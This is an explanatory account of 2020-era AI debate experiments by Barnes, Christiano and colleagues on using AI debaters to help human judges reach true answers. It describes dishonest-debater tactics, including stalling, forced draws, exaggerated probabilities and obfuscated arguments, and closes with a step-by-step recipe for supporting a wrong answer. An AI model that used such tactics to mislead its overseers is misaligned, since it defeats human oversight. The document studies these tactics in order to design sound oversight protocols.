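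The second game used teams of two and did not depend on good faith to the same extent. Call the debaters Ann and Ben, and their partners Amy and Bill. Amy and Bill leave the room while Ann and Ben debate. Ann and Ben can write notes about what they mean, which both of them can read but the judge cannot. If Ann suspects that Ben has changed the meaning of an earlier statement to suit the current argument, she can challenge his answer:

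1. Bill reads the debate and the notes only up to the statement in question, and gives his own answer.
2. Amy reads the whole debate and sees both answers without knowing whose is whose.
3. Amy guesses which answer is Bill's. If she is right, her team wins the debate.

Bill plays Ben's earlier copy. If Ben has been honest, the two answers should look alike and Amy can only guess. If Ben has changed his answer to escape an attack, it should differ from Bill's in a way Amy can recognise.

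The team had not tested this version by February 2020 and expected to find problems with it. Readers soon noticed that a team that expects to lose should always challenge, because Amy will be right half the time even if she guesses at random. One commenter proposed restricting challenges to yes-or-no questions and giving Ann the win if Ben and Bill disagree. Bill's answer would then settle the matter without Amy. But the same commenter pointed out that Ann could ask something so obscure that two honest partners might well answer differently. Another commenter suggested that Ben and Bill could agree to always say yes.

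### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues also claimed that cross-examination lets debate settle harder questions in theory. Irving and colleagues had shown that debate with perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE. Without cross-examination, it can settle nothing beyond PSPACE, because a computer can find the best moves in any debate by trying every possible line of play. This takes only about as much memory as one transcript, which can be no longer than what the judge can read. With cross-examination, the team said, debate can settle any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP contains PSPACE, and computer scientists generally believe that it is larger.

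The team explained the gain with the example of a computation that takes 2ⁿ steps. For *n* = 100, no computer could finish it. A state is the entire contents of the computer's memory at one moment. The dishonest debater falsely claims that the computation ends in state *C*. To support this claim, the debater says that it starts in state *A* and passes through state *B* halfway.

If the states are short enough to write out, the honest debater can win as in the prime-counting game. Each time the dishonest debater names a midpoint, the honest debater attacks a half that contains an error. After a hundred halvings, the dispute is about a single step.

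The problem arises when the memory holds more than the judge can read. The dishonest debater can then describe only part of each state, and after a couple of rounds the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all ambiguous. Exponentially many complete midpoint states may fit the first half, and exponentially many others may fit the second, but none fits both. The dishonest debater can choose a state that fits whichever half is under attack, much as "the iceberg" could lose or regain its air. The honest debater cannot find out which half to attack with any manageable number of questions.

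Cross-examination lets the honest debater question a copy of the opponent, saved at the start of the debate, about any bit of the memory (a 0 or a 1) at any step. The copy does not know which half anyone will attack. If such copies give one of the two answers more than half the time for every bit at every step, their usual answers form a complete record of the computation, even though nobody writes it down.

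The honest debater can then play as if the dishonest debater had committed to that record at the beginning. The record must contain a false step, because the claimed result is false. The honest debater finds that step and narrows the debate to it by repeated halving. A single step involves few enough bits for the judge to read them all. If the dishonest debater sticks to the record, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If the dishonest debater changes one of the bits, the honest debater asks several early copies about that bit and shows the judge a contradictory answer.

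NEXP problems require evidence of this kind, which may be exponentially long, but the judge examines only the small part that matters. Theorists had found around 1990 that a checker can settle NEXP problems by questioning two provers who cannot communicate. The separate copies in cross-examination play a role similar to that of the two provers.

The argument depends on the honest debater knowing what the copies would say. Barnes and colleagues argued that it would, because the two debaters are copies of the same model and each knows everything the other knows. A commenter objected that even identical players might spend their effort on their own side of a question and learn little about the other side. Another replied that the debaters could share a single model's internal calculations as well as its learned parameters, though this remained uncertain. A third found the team's proof hard to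 follow and asked for a version in standard terms. Barnes and Christiano later stressed that the NEXP result, like the PSPACE result, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

Later theory kept the idea of checking one step of a long record. In one protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the first debater writes out an entire computation, the second points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that location. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses the same kind of cross-examination to limit how much of a debate a judge has to read. For a computation built from simple logic gates, the number of bits the judge reads grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of gates, so doubling the computation adds only a fixed amount of reading. The newer prover-estimator form of debate has no counterarguments. AISI, the UK government's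 AI Security Institute, lists restoring them, and perhaps cross-examination, as an open problem.

### Unstable play and forced draws

Barnes and colleagues had doubts about several of their rules, including how a judge should decide a debate that ends early because neither side is challenging an objection. They told judges to assume that they would more likely than not have accepted each conceded objection if it had been debated, and that every obvious good objection had been raised. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this was wrong.

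But debaters may raise or concede objections for tactical reasons. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that has a better than 10% chance of success. If an objection has a 20% chance, the honest debater would win a round about it 80% of the time, but should concede it if doing so leaves a 90% chance of winning the debate. The judge would then conclude from the concession that the objection was probably good, when it was probably bad. If the judge learned to expect such concessions, they would interpret them differently, and the debaters would have to change their tactics again.

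They also worried that cross-examination would make training unstable. A dishonest debater does best when all its copies give the same answer, which avoids contradictions, and when the opponent can't predict that answer and so doesn't know which part of the argument to attack. These two conditions conflict because the opponent is also a copy of the debater.

Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another. Teammates must make the same move or lose, and they have no way to agree on a move in secret. If they can reliably choose rock, their opponents, being copies, can predict it and play paper. If each picks at random, they will match only one time in three. The researchers thought that cross-examination created a game with no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the players used, at least one of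 them could gain by switching. A model trained on this game might keep changing its strategy and never settle on honesty.

A dishonest debater might also aim for a draw by stalling or confusing everyone, and cross-examination might offer new ways to do so. Barnes and colleagues hoped to find these tactics by playing more debates and to remove them one at a time, as they had with evasion and ambiguity. They had already found that a dishonest debater could force a draw without changing the meaning of anything, by presenting an argument so long or confusing that the honest debater, though sure it was wrong, did not know which part to challenge.

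## Arguments too long for either debater to check, February 2020

Beth Barnes and her colleagues called the problem of arguments too long for either debater to check the long computation problem. Their example came from a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Barnes played both debaters, so the two sides were equally good at physics and the honest one knew everything the dishonest one was thinking. The honest side still could not refute the dishonest argument.

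### Two pipes and a perpetual-motion machine

Without friction, both pipes squirt water equally far. Barnes was sure of this because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual-motion machine. Suppose both pipes lead out of the same tank and end at the same height, but water leaves the first pipe faster than the second. Any frictionless flow can also run backwards, so water entering the mouth of the second pipe at the speed it normally leaves would climb back to the top of the tank. The faster jet from the first pipe could drive water back in this way and have energy left over to turn a wheel. The water would circulate forever and turn the wheel without fuel, which is impossible.

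The dishonest argument relied on Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a flowing liquid to its pressure. As Barnes and colleagues set it out, the argument went roughly like this:

1. Where water flows faster at the same height, its pressure is lower.
2. The pressure is therefore higher in one pipe than in the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt farther.
4. One pipe therefore squirts farther than the other.

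Barnes could tell that this argument was wrong without examining its steps. The jets are equal if the water loses no energy, as Bernoulli's principle assumes. Real water loses some energy to friction, but a correct argument for unequal jets would have to involve friction or some other loss. She was "pretty sure" that the argument failed, but she could not identify the faulty step.

A simplified set-up shows how such an argument can fail. Suppose two level pipes leave a tank 1.25 metres below the water's surface. Their mouths are the same size, but one pipe is much wider than the other until just before its mouth. Water moves more slowly in the wide pipe, so its pressure is higher there.

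| | Wide pipe | Narrow pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Speed inside the pipe | 1 metre per second | 4 metres per second |
| Energy of motion, per litre | 0.5 joules | 8 joules |
| Energy from pressure, per litre | 12 joules | 4.5 joules |
| Total energy, per litre | 12.5 joules | 12.5 joules |
| Speed on leaving the mouth | 5 metres per second | 5 metres per second |

The third step is false here. The wide pipe has more pressure to speed the water up, but its water starts out slower, and the two differences cancel. The step sounds right because it is true in more familiar cases. For example, water squirts farther from a hole near the bottom of a tank than from one near the top, if both streams fall the same distance, because the pressure is higher at the bottom.

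An honest debater who saw this could win with one objection, but one who didn't see it had no good move under the February 2020 rules. Objecting to Bernoulli's principle would have meant staking the whole debate on denying something true. Objecting to every step would not have helped, because the dishonest debater chose which objection the next round would be about and could pick one aimed at a true step.

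Cross-examination catches a debater who changes the meaning of a phrase, but it could not find the false step in the pipe debate, because a copy of the debater could have defined every word consistently and still not have known where the error was.

### Why the judge should not weigh the two cases

The perpetual-motion argument is shorter than the Bernoulli argument and arguably more convincing, so a judge who compared them might well have chosen the right answer. Barnes and colleagues recognised this but did not want to rely on that comparison, because they expected judging one very small claim to work better than weighing two large arguments in subjects the judge did not understand.

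The pipe debate was an unusually favourable case for weighing. Many people who know little physics have heard that perpetual motion is impossible, so they can reject a long argument without following it. For most hard questions, a layperson knows no such rule. The judge would have to go by which argument sounded better, which is how dishonest debaters had already won free-text debates.

The team therefore kept a default rule that the judge treats an argument as correct if the other debater cannot show a flaw in it. Debate can save a judge work only with some rule of this kind, because the judge accepts most of the argument tree without reading it. Barnes told Filan that winning a debate is evidence for an answer only if the opponent is "actually bringing up all the relevant criticisms". In the pipe debate, the opponent wanted to raise the relevant criticism but could not find it.

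Dropping the rule would cause the opposite problem. If a debater could defeat an argument by saying it must contain a mistake somewhere, dishonest debaters would say this about sound arguments. Limiting the length of arguments would avoid both problems, but it would also rule out the questions for which people need debate. Irving, who had hired Barnes to run the experiments, described such a question to Filan in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022). A model might draw a conclusion from 100 terabytes of data. Nobody could read the full justification, so the model would have to show people the part that would most affect whether they agreed. When the conclusion is wrong, that part is the flaw, and a debater has to know where it is.

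Barnes and colleagues usually described the result as a forced draw, though in one of their examples the dishonest debater wins outright. The outcome depends on which arguments the debate covers. If it covers only the dishonest argument and nobody finds a flaw, the dishonest debater wins. If it also covers the honest argument, that argument survives too, because it is sound, and the judge is left with two unrefuted arguments for opposite answers. Even in a draw, a judge who tossed a coin would be right only half the time, far below the team's target of 90%, and training would no longer reward honesty.

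### The string that nobody can find

Along with the pipe debate, Barnes and colleagues described two abstract cases of the problem. They credited Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, with helpful ideas about it.

In the first, the question is whether any string of 0s and 1s passes a certain test. A string that passes is called a witness, because producing one settles the question. The honest debater has a sound argument that a witness exists but doesn't know what it is. This is common in mathematics. For example, if an office gives each of 1,001 files a code from 000 to 999, at least two files must share a code, but we can't tell from this argument which two.

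The dishonest debater claims that there is no witness and divides the claim into two cases: no string that begins with 0 passes the test, and no string that begins with 1 does. A witness does exist and must begin with 0 or 1, so at least one of the cases is false, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater picks a case, the dishonest debater divides it again by the second digit, and they continue until only one string is left for the judge to test.

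If the strings have 20 binary digits, there are 1,048,576 of them. If only one passes, an honest debater who picks at random will find it about once in a million debates. In all the others, the judge tests a string that fails, just as the dishonest debater said it would.

The honest debater would have to know the witness already to pick correctly every time, because each of the 20 correct choices gives one of its digits. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know it, and can write "No string beginning with 0 passes" and every later division into cases with almost no effort. Irving and colleagues had based their proposal on the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but here lying is easy, and refuting the lie may take more computation than either debater can do.

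### Eight errors among 1,024 blocks

A judge might become suspicious of a debater who rules out a million strings without giving a reason for any of them. In the second abstract case, the dishonest debater makes specific claims that are nearly all true.

The debaters have to count the items in a long interval that have some property. They can count short stretches exactly, but for longer ones they usually have only an estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low. They do, however, know the exact total for the whole interval. The dishonest debater claims a total slightly above the true one and, as in the prime-counting game, must divide it between the two halves.

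Suppose the interval consists of 1,024 blocks, each short enough to count exactly, and contains 50,000 items. The dishonest debater claims 50,008. To divide this number between the two halves of the interval, the debater first estimates the count in each, say 25,010 and 24,990. These add up to 50,000, 8 short of the claim, so the debater adds 4 to each and claims 25,014 and 24,994.

The honest debater knows that the total is false, so at least one of these numbers must be false too. But the first half might really contain 25,014 items, in which case the second contains 24,986 and the entire error is in the second claim. Or the second claim might be right and the first 8 too high. The honest debater can make the same estimates and see that each claim is 4 above the estimate. But if estimates for intervals of this size are often wrong by 50, the honest debater can't tell from that difference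 which claim is false. The honest debater has to choose a half at random, and the dishonest debater divides it in the same way.

| Halvings so far | Blocks still in dispute | Expected excess in the claimed count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 8 |
| 1 | 512 | 4 |
| 3 | 128 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 1/4 |
| 7 | 8 | 1/16 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/128 |

The excess halves on average at each step, while the estimates become more accurate because the intervals are shorter. After about three halvings, the dishonest debater's count is only about one item too high. Items come in whole numbers, so from then on the surplus item usually lies in one half or the other, and the honest debater picks the wrong half about as often as the right one.

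By the last step, the claim about the remaining block is probably true. If eight of the 1,024 blocks have a false count, random halving ends on one of them about 0.8% of the time (8/1,024). The honest debater would have to repeat the debate 89 times to have an even chance of exposing the lie. To be certain of finding a false block, the honest debater might have to do the count for more than a thousand blocks, while the dishonest debater makes only two estimates per round.

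The actual number of errors depends on how good the estimates are, since a debater with a poor estimate must make larger corrections later. Barnes and colleagues gave the general rule that the honest debater will probably find no errors if there are many more rounds than log₂(errors), because each random choice puts half of the remaining errors out of reach. With eight errors, log₂(8) is 3, and this debate has ten rounds.

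The nine-primes debate had the same structure, but anyone can count the primes up to 20, so the honest debater always knew which count was wrong and won easily. With 1,024 blocks, the honest debater will lose almost every time, even if the dishonest debater is just as specific and commits to every number in advance.

### What people had foreseen

The 2018 paper's proof had avoided this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who could count every block or find any witness. Elsewhere in the paper, Irving and colleagues came close to describing the problem.

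Irving and colleagues imagined two AI systems debating a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge had never studied. One of them, Alice, claims that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake, and the debate then narrows to an inference simple enough for the judge to check. They asked whether a debater might slip in a statement with a hidden flaw that the other failed to point out, but they treated this mainly as a question of whether people could follow and judge such a debate. Alice can name the lemma and the page from the start, whereas an honest debater in Barnes's position would know only that there was a mistake somewhere in the thousands of pages.

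Their discussion of simulations involving chance came closer. A dishonest debater could choose the random events so that every step looked plausible while the final result was extremely unlikely. Suppose a storm occurs on one day in ten, independently of the weather on other days. A storm on any one day would not look suspicious, but thirty stormy days in a row would have a probability of one in 10³⁰. The honest debater might find a measurement showing that the whole sequence was implausible, but Irving and colleagues did not believe one would always exist, and they left the problem open. Unlike in the counting example, no single step has to be false.

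They also suggested letting each debater see the other's internal calculations, which they wrote would make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Barnes's two-sided debate fits that description. She knew the dishonest side's intentions, since they were her own, but this did not help her refute the argument.

In their December 2020 update, Barnes and Christiano wrote that Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier, warning that debate might fail when the best play takes too much computation for real debaters. The update linked to a document containing one of these warnings, but a reader commented that the document was private, so outsiders cannot check how closely it anticipated what happened in the experiments.

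*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), written outside OpenAI, had included stalling in a mathematical model of debate. In the model, the world is a long list of numbers, and the debaters take turns revealing one number each. The judge updates correctly on each one but only has patience for so many. A dishonest debater can stall by revealing an unlikely problem for the honest side, which must then use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fact that solves it. In a debate about where to go on holiday, one side might say that the airport in Bali has closed, and the other would have to reply that it will reopen before the trip.

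The problem and its solution don't affect the judge's initial estimate, because both are improbable and they cancel out. But once the judge hears about the problem without the solution, the estimate for the true answer drops to zero. The dishonest debater can do this again with other problems, or raise one that takes many turns to explain away, so the wrong answer may be ahead when the judge runs out of patience.

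Kovařík and Carey assumed that both debaters could see the whole list. Their honest debater always knows the right reply and loses for lack of time. Extra turns would help that debater, but they would not have helped Barnes unless they let her work out which step was wrong. Kovařík and Carey mentioned that the model could be extended to debaters with incomplete information. They also suggested countering stalling with a second debate about whether a debater was arguing fairly, but warned that this might be even harder to judge than the original question.

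The pipe debate showed that the problem could arise between people discussing ordinary physics in plain language. The puzzle does not seem to involve the huge search spaces of the abstract cases, which a designer might hope to keep out of debate, and it has a short, sound argument for the right answer. The dishonest side needed only a few familiar statements about pressure, arranged so that its opponent could not untangle them.

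A better physicist might have found the flaw in this debate, but that would not show that debate was safe from the problem, because an equally skilled dishonest debater might have built a harder argument. One debate also could not show how often a person could build such an argument. In February 2020, Barnes and colleagues called this a "promising dishonest strategy" that concerned them, and listed it as the next problem to work on. Barnes and Christiano did not report that dishonest debaters could frequently create this situation until December, when they also had a general recipe for building such arguments. They considered that frequency the one new part of their finding, because it suggested that the strategy might work on many kinds of question.

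## Further rule changes and the search for skilled deceivers, 2020

After February 2020, arguments too long to check remained a problem, and as people played more debates, they found other ways for a dishonest debater to win or avoid losing. Barnes and Christiano ran the project that year. William Saunders built the web interface, Joe Collman helped design the rules, and several colleagues and contractors played the debaters. In the appendix to their December update, Barnes and Christiano listed each failure they had found and the rule they introduced to fix it.

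### Asking which answer is better

The team had been treating each claim in a debate as either true or false, but some claims are not clearly either. Barnes gave Filan the classic example, "The king of France is bald". France has no king, so the sentence is hardly true, but calling it false seems to imply that France has a king who isn't bald. A reader of the February write-up had raised a similar problem, using the question "Are viruses alive?", which has no right answer until someone defines "alive".

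The team therefore changed the rules so that each round was about a question instead of a claim. Both debaters answer the question, and the judge decides whose answer is better. To support an answer, a debater asks several smaller questions and answers them. The opponent can propose a different answer to any of them, and the next round is about one of the questions they disagree on. A debater asked whether viruses are alive could now say that they carry genes and evolve but cannot reproduce outside a cell. A judge might well prefer this answer to a plain yes or no.

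The change also let debaters express uncertainty. Barnes told Filan that a debater who says "probably this, but possibly that" can beat a confident opponent by showing that the opponent is overconfident.

But which answer is better may depend on what the judge cares about. Barnes described a case from Policy Debate in which a team stopped arguing that its answer was correct and argued instead that the judges should choose it because this would make debating more fun, which would benefit students. She did not think the rules should forbid all such appeals, because people will also want to ask AI systems what they ought to do. She and Evan Hubinger had imagined a debater who tells the judge that they will suffer horribly unless they pick its answer. The experiments did not address this danger, since the researchers had assumed that judges would follow their instructions.

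Asking for the better answer did not stop a debater from misleading the judge with true statements. In the iceberg puzzle, a dishonest debater could ask whether the air in the bubble has weight and whether it escapes when the ice melts. The honest debater would have to answer yes to both. This would leave the two sides nothing to disagree about in the next round, and the judge might conclude that the water level falls.

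Barnes and Christiano therefore added a further question to every argument: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The honest debater can accept that the air has weight and escapes, then choose this question for the next round and explain that the surrounding air helps hold up the iceberg, which cancels the effect of the weight of the air inside. The February rules had already let debaters object to how an opponent's claims fitted together, and the new question let them keep doing so after the format changed. The question helps only debaters who can see what the true statements leave out, which the forum member neorich could not do at first.

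### Paying to choose the next round

The team also needed a fair way to choose the subject of the next round. In February, it had let the dishonest debater choose, as a deliberately harsh test. A fairer method was to pick at random between subjects proposed by the two debaters. But a dishonest debater could then propose the same question every time, and the debate might never reach something the judge could understand.

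Barnes told Filan that the team worried about dishonest debaters forcing draws as much as about them winning, because debates that always end in a draw are useless for training. Letting the judge choose the subject would not have helped, because only the debaters know which alleged mistake is real.

The team's solution was to make debaters pay for the choice with a small part of their score. At the end of each round, both say whether they are willing to pay:

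- If neither is willing, the debate ends.
- If one is willing, that debater chooses the subject of the next round.
- If both are willing, the rules select one of them at random.

Suppose a debater gains 100 points for winning and loses 2 for each choice. An honest debater who needs five choices to reach a false statement loses 10 points but gains 100. A dishonest debater who chooses the same question five times also loses 10 points but is no closer to winning. If the honest argument is sound, no choice will lead to a mistake, so the dishonest debater cannot win the points back. The deductions also discourage circular arguments, because a debater who keeps supporting one claim with another never reaches anything the judge can check.

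The number of points charged for each choice must be neither too high nor too low. At 25 points per choice, the honest debater would have to spend 125 points to expose the false statement and would do better to leave it alone. If the charge were close to zero, a debater could stall with almost no penalty. Even with a well-chosen charge, a determined staller would still control about half the rounds when both debaters are willing to spend points, though the staller would lose points for each of those rounds.

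The rule works because a debater who knows where the flaw is expects to earn back the points they spend. Barnes called being able to use this knowledge, instead of the judge's guesses, the "magic" in the rule. But an honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the flaw is, as Barnes did in the pipe debate, and then they can't expect to earn the points back.

In the counting debate with 1,024 blocks, for example, getting down to a single block takes ten choices, which would use up 20 points. Guessing exposes a false count only about 0.8% of the time, so the 100-point prize is worth less than 1 point on average, and the honest debater should refuse to spend the points. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument should also refuse, because there is no flaw to find. The rule therefore rewards debaters for knowing where a flaw is. The honest debater normally knows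 this, but did not in the debates that worried the team most.

### Answers with probabilities

Debaters are sometimes unsure of a fact or the result of a long calculation, so they need to be able to answer with a probability. But if the judge just picks the better answer, a debater can gain by exaggerating.

Barnes and Christiano gave the example of a claim with a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the claim turns out to be true, the higher number looks better, so the dishonest debater comes out ahead 98% of the time. A model trained to win as many debates as possible would learn to exaggerate.

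The team's solution was to train debaters to maximize their expected score instead of their number of wins, and to score their probabilities with a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, debaters score best on average by stating the probability they actually believe. One example is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a debater gave to what turned out to be true. These scores are negative, with scores closer to zero being better, and are measured in nats, the unit of evidence based on natural logarithms.

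| The claim turns out to be | Chance | Honest debater's score (98%) | Dishonest debater's score (99.99%) | Honest debater's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 98% | −0.020 | −0.0001 | −0.020 |
| False | 2% | −3.912 | −9.210 | +5.298 |
| Average | | −0.098 | −0.184 | +0.086 |

The dishonest debater gains very little when the claim is true and loses heavily when it is false. Across 100 such claims, two of them false, the dishonest debater would gain about 2 nats in total on the true ones and lose about 10.6 on the false ones, leaving the honest debater ahead by an average of about 0.086 nats per claim.

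This lead depends on rare events. In a set of 34 such claims, there is about an even chance that none will be false, and then the dishonest debater scores higher. The score can still reward honesty in training, where a model plays a very large number of debates, but in a few debates between people it would often reward the debater who exaggerates.

Another difficulty arises when the answers to two questions are linked. The dishonest argument in the pipe debate included the claims that the pressure is higher in one pipe (*A*) and that higher pressure makes water squirt farther (*B*). Together they imply that the jets are unequal. An honest debater who knows that the jets are equal also knows that *A* and *B* cannot both be true, but may not know which is false and might give each a 50% chance of being true. Anyone who treats the claims as independent will then calculate a 25% chance that both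 are true, although the honest debater is sure that they aren't.

Barnes and Christiano solved this by having both debaters answer each question as if the debater who wrote it had answered their own earlier questions correctly. The honest debater now gives *A* a 50% chance, and gives *B* a zero chance if *A* is true. Multiplying the two gives a zero chance that both are true, which is what the honest debater believes.

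The same method works for longer arguments. Suppose a dishonest argument contains ten claims and the honest debater knows that exactly one is false, but has no idea which. Giving each claim a 90% chance of being true would imply a 35% chance that all ten are true. Under the new rule, the honest debater starts at 90% and becomes more doubtful with each claim, reaching 50% for the ninth and 0% for the tenth. These answers correctly imply that the argument is certainly wrong, but they don't show which claim is false. The tenth claim gets 0% only because it comes last, and would have got 90% if it had come first.

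### Screening judges and settling the wording

Barnes and Christiano also found that judges recruited through Positly, an online service for finding study participants, often made poor decisions. This seemed to be at least partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. If a careless judge picks the wrong answer, the experimenters learn little about the rules.

They therefore gave candidates a short test of attention and critical reasoning, along with a physics quiz that was much easier than the debate problems. To become a judge, a candidate had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one physics question wrong. The second condition kept out people who might solve the debate problem themselves.

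The reasoning test was strict. Someone with a 90% chance of getting each question right would pass about 59% of the time, and someone with a 60% chance would pass only about 8% of the time. The physics condition was looser, because a candidate who knew a lot of physics could still get one easy question wrong.

Sources differ on where the judges came from. When Barnes advertised for dishonest debaters in August 2020, she wrote that the team had a way of selecting good judges through Mechanical Turk. The December update named Positly instead, but Barnes again named Mechanical Turk when she spoke to Filan the following year. The team may have used both services.

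Debaters also could not always tell what a physics puzzle was asking or which simplifications they could make, and might then spend the debate arguing about the wording. Longer explanations might still have left something unclear, so Barnes and Christiano introduced a "question-definer", a person the debaters could ask what the problem meant.

In the iceberg puzzle, for instance, a debater might ask whether the air in the bubble is at ordinary pressure, because highly compressed air would change the right answer. The question-definer can read other problems from the same set to learn which assumptions are usual, but does not see the debate or the answer. The question-definer should know no more physics than a judge, because someone who had worked out the answer could easily give it away or choose a meaning that favoured one side.

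The team also changed one of the games that stood in for cross-examination. In the February version, a player had to guess which of two answers came from an opponent who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. In the December version, the questioned debater's teammate read the debate up to the disputed statement and answered for the team. This gave debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they meant and prevented anyone from winning by guessing.

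### Recruiting people to lie

In February, Barnes and colleagues had planned to bring in outsiders to attack the rules once the team could no longer easily break them. On 19 August 2020, Barnes published a call for people to play the dishonest debater. She wrote that the team expected the better answer to win if the honest debater understood why it was better and had practised the honest strategy a little. The volunteers were to prove this wrong by beating trained honest debaters.

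She wanted people who could understand the physics and probability puzzles in the problem set and were "very good at argumentation and deception". She also wanted them to believe that some dishonest strategy ought to win under the team's rules, so that they would keep looking for one. They were to be as adversarial as possible during debates, but had to work with the team on fair rules for the test.

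Judges would have five minutes to decide the final round, whereas the February target had allowed ten to read the debate and decide. The shorter limit suited rules meant to reduce a dispute to something small, but it left judges little time to work out a confusing exchange.

An addition to the call offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over at least two months. Barnes did not offer to pay dishonest debaters at first, but she asked people whether they would take part for pay or prizes.

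This arrangement matched the claim the team wanted to test, which was about honest debaters with some practice, but it would have made honest wins hard to interpret. A paid honest debater with weeks of training might beat a new volunteer even under rules that favoured lying. The team would have learned more from a win for the volunteer, because it would have come despite the honest side's greater experience.

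Barnes planned to start with a few volunteers because she expected the first debates to expose faults in the experiment unrelated to the debate rules. If the team fixed those faults and the rules still worked, it would probably recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. Barnes and Christiano did not report how many volunteers took part or how often they won. In December, they wrote mainly about the one dishonest tactic that none of the new rules could stop.

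## What an obfuscated argument is and how to build one, December 2020

On 23 December 2020, Barnes and Christiano renamed the remaining dishonest tactic the obfuscated argument and described it more precisely. They wrote that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had no fix and thought the problem might limit amplification as well as debate.

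In February, the team knew of a few arguments that neither debater could check, such as the one about Bernoulli's principle. By December, they could describe how to make such arguments on purpose. The dishonest debater can build the argument in small steps as the debate goes on, without knowing more than the honest debater or having a long calculation ready. Each step may be short and clear, but it is hard to tell which steps are false.

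### Few flaws in a large argument

Both debaters know that the conclusion of an obfuscated argument is false, but three things keep the honest debater from showing it:

- Only a small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a debater who searches it in any simple way is unlikely to find one of them.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are.

An obfuscated argument must have more steps than a debater can check, so ten is too few. It must also have very few false steps. If 300 of 1,000 steps were false, a debater who picked one at random would have a 30% chance of finding a false one. If only one were false, the chance would be 1 in 1,000. The debater's best honest reply would then be that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which is accurate but doesn't direct the judge to any particular step.

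*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* has a shorter definition, in which exactly one sub-claim is false and the opponent can only guess which one. This definition makes the odds easier to calculate, but it is narrower than Barnes and Christiano's, which allowed for several flaws as long as they were hard to find.

They also added a fourth condition. The honest debater often has a sound argument for the right answer, but the dishonest debater can claim that it too contains a mistake somewhere. The honest debater can reply that the dishonest debater would have found any such mistake. An obfuscated argument works only if the honest debater can't convince the judge of this.

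The strength of the reply depends on how good the opponent is at finding flaws in arguments of that kind. Suppose the judge initially thinks the honest argument is as likely to be flawed as sound, and the opponent fails to point to a flaw. If the opponent would have found any flaw 99% of the time, the chance that there is one drops to about 1%. If the opponent would have found it only 1% of the time, the chance stays at almost 50%.

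The honest debater may be unable to use this reply for any of three reasons. The reply may be untrue, because the opponent could easily have missed a flaw. The honest debater may not know whether it is true, or may know that it is true but be unable to explain why to the judge, for instance because they rely on an intuition from seeing many similar arguments.

### The factors of RSA-2048

To illustrate the problem, Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes. Finding those primes is so hard that a widely used form of encryption relies on numbers like this one. The debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any factors other than 1 and itself.

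The honest debater can show that it does without finding them. Primality tests use patterns that hold for every prime. For example, if *p* is an odd prime, dividing 2^(*p*−1) by *p* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 can't be prime. This calculation does not reveal that 91 is 7 times 13. The honest debater runs a more refined test on RSA-2048, which shows that the number has factors, and then defends the test with two claims:

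1. A certain lemma is true.
2. If the lemma is true, the test is always right when it identifies a number as having factors.

The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and also makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than *X*.

The dishonest debater chooses *X* so that the two claims seem equally likely to both debaters. The honest debater can only reply that at least one of the claims must be false. According to Barnes and Christiano, an honest debater who reliably knew which claim to attack could factor RSA-2048.

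The first choice is an exception, because the honest debater can make it correctly without factoring anything. One of the two prime factors is smaller than the square root of RSA-2048, and the other is larger. If *X* is below the square root, the second claim must be false, and if *X* is above it, the first must be false.

The dishonest debater can avoid this by discussing only the numbers up to the square root, because a number with no prime factor in that range is prime. For RSA-2048, the range contains exactly one prime factor. Each time the dishonest debater cuts the range in half, that factor lies in one of the halves, and an honest debater who always knew which one would find it after about a thousand cuts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar version in which the dishonest debater divides the numbers into more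 than two intervals, claims that none contains a factor, and divides again whichever interval the opponent challenges. Both debaters can run a primality test and be confident that a factor exists, but neither can find one efficiently.

Even so, Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would cause trouble in a real debate. When Barnes raised it with him, Filan pointed out that there are efficient tests for whether a number is prime. Barnes replied that a dishonest debater could claim to know that the proof that the test works contains a mistake, but not where it is. But this proof is not very long, and finding a mistake in it would clearly be much easier than factoring RSA-2048.

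The judge could therefore take the dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake as good evidence that the proof is sound, but the honest debater's failure to find a factor would not be evidence that none exists. The fourth condition does not hold, and judges could learn to reject arguments that depend on a famously hard calculation. A reader of the December update also asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest argument. Nothing in the example rules that out if the proof is short enough.

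Barnes told Filan that it may be enough for a dishonest debater to make a series of confusing claims about physics and keep supporting them with further claims, without using a known hard problem from cryptography.

### A recipe for supporting a wrong answer

Barnes and Christiano gave a general method for constructing these arguments:

1. Start with an answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
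2. Choose a related sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the sub-claim is substantial enough to support your answer if you are allowed to assume it, even if it is actually false.
4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
5. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies your answer.

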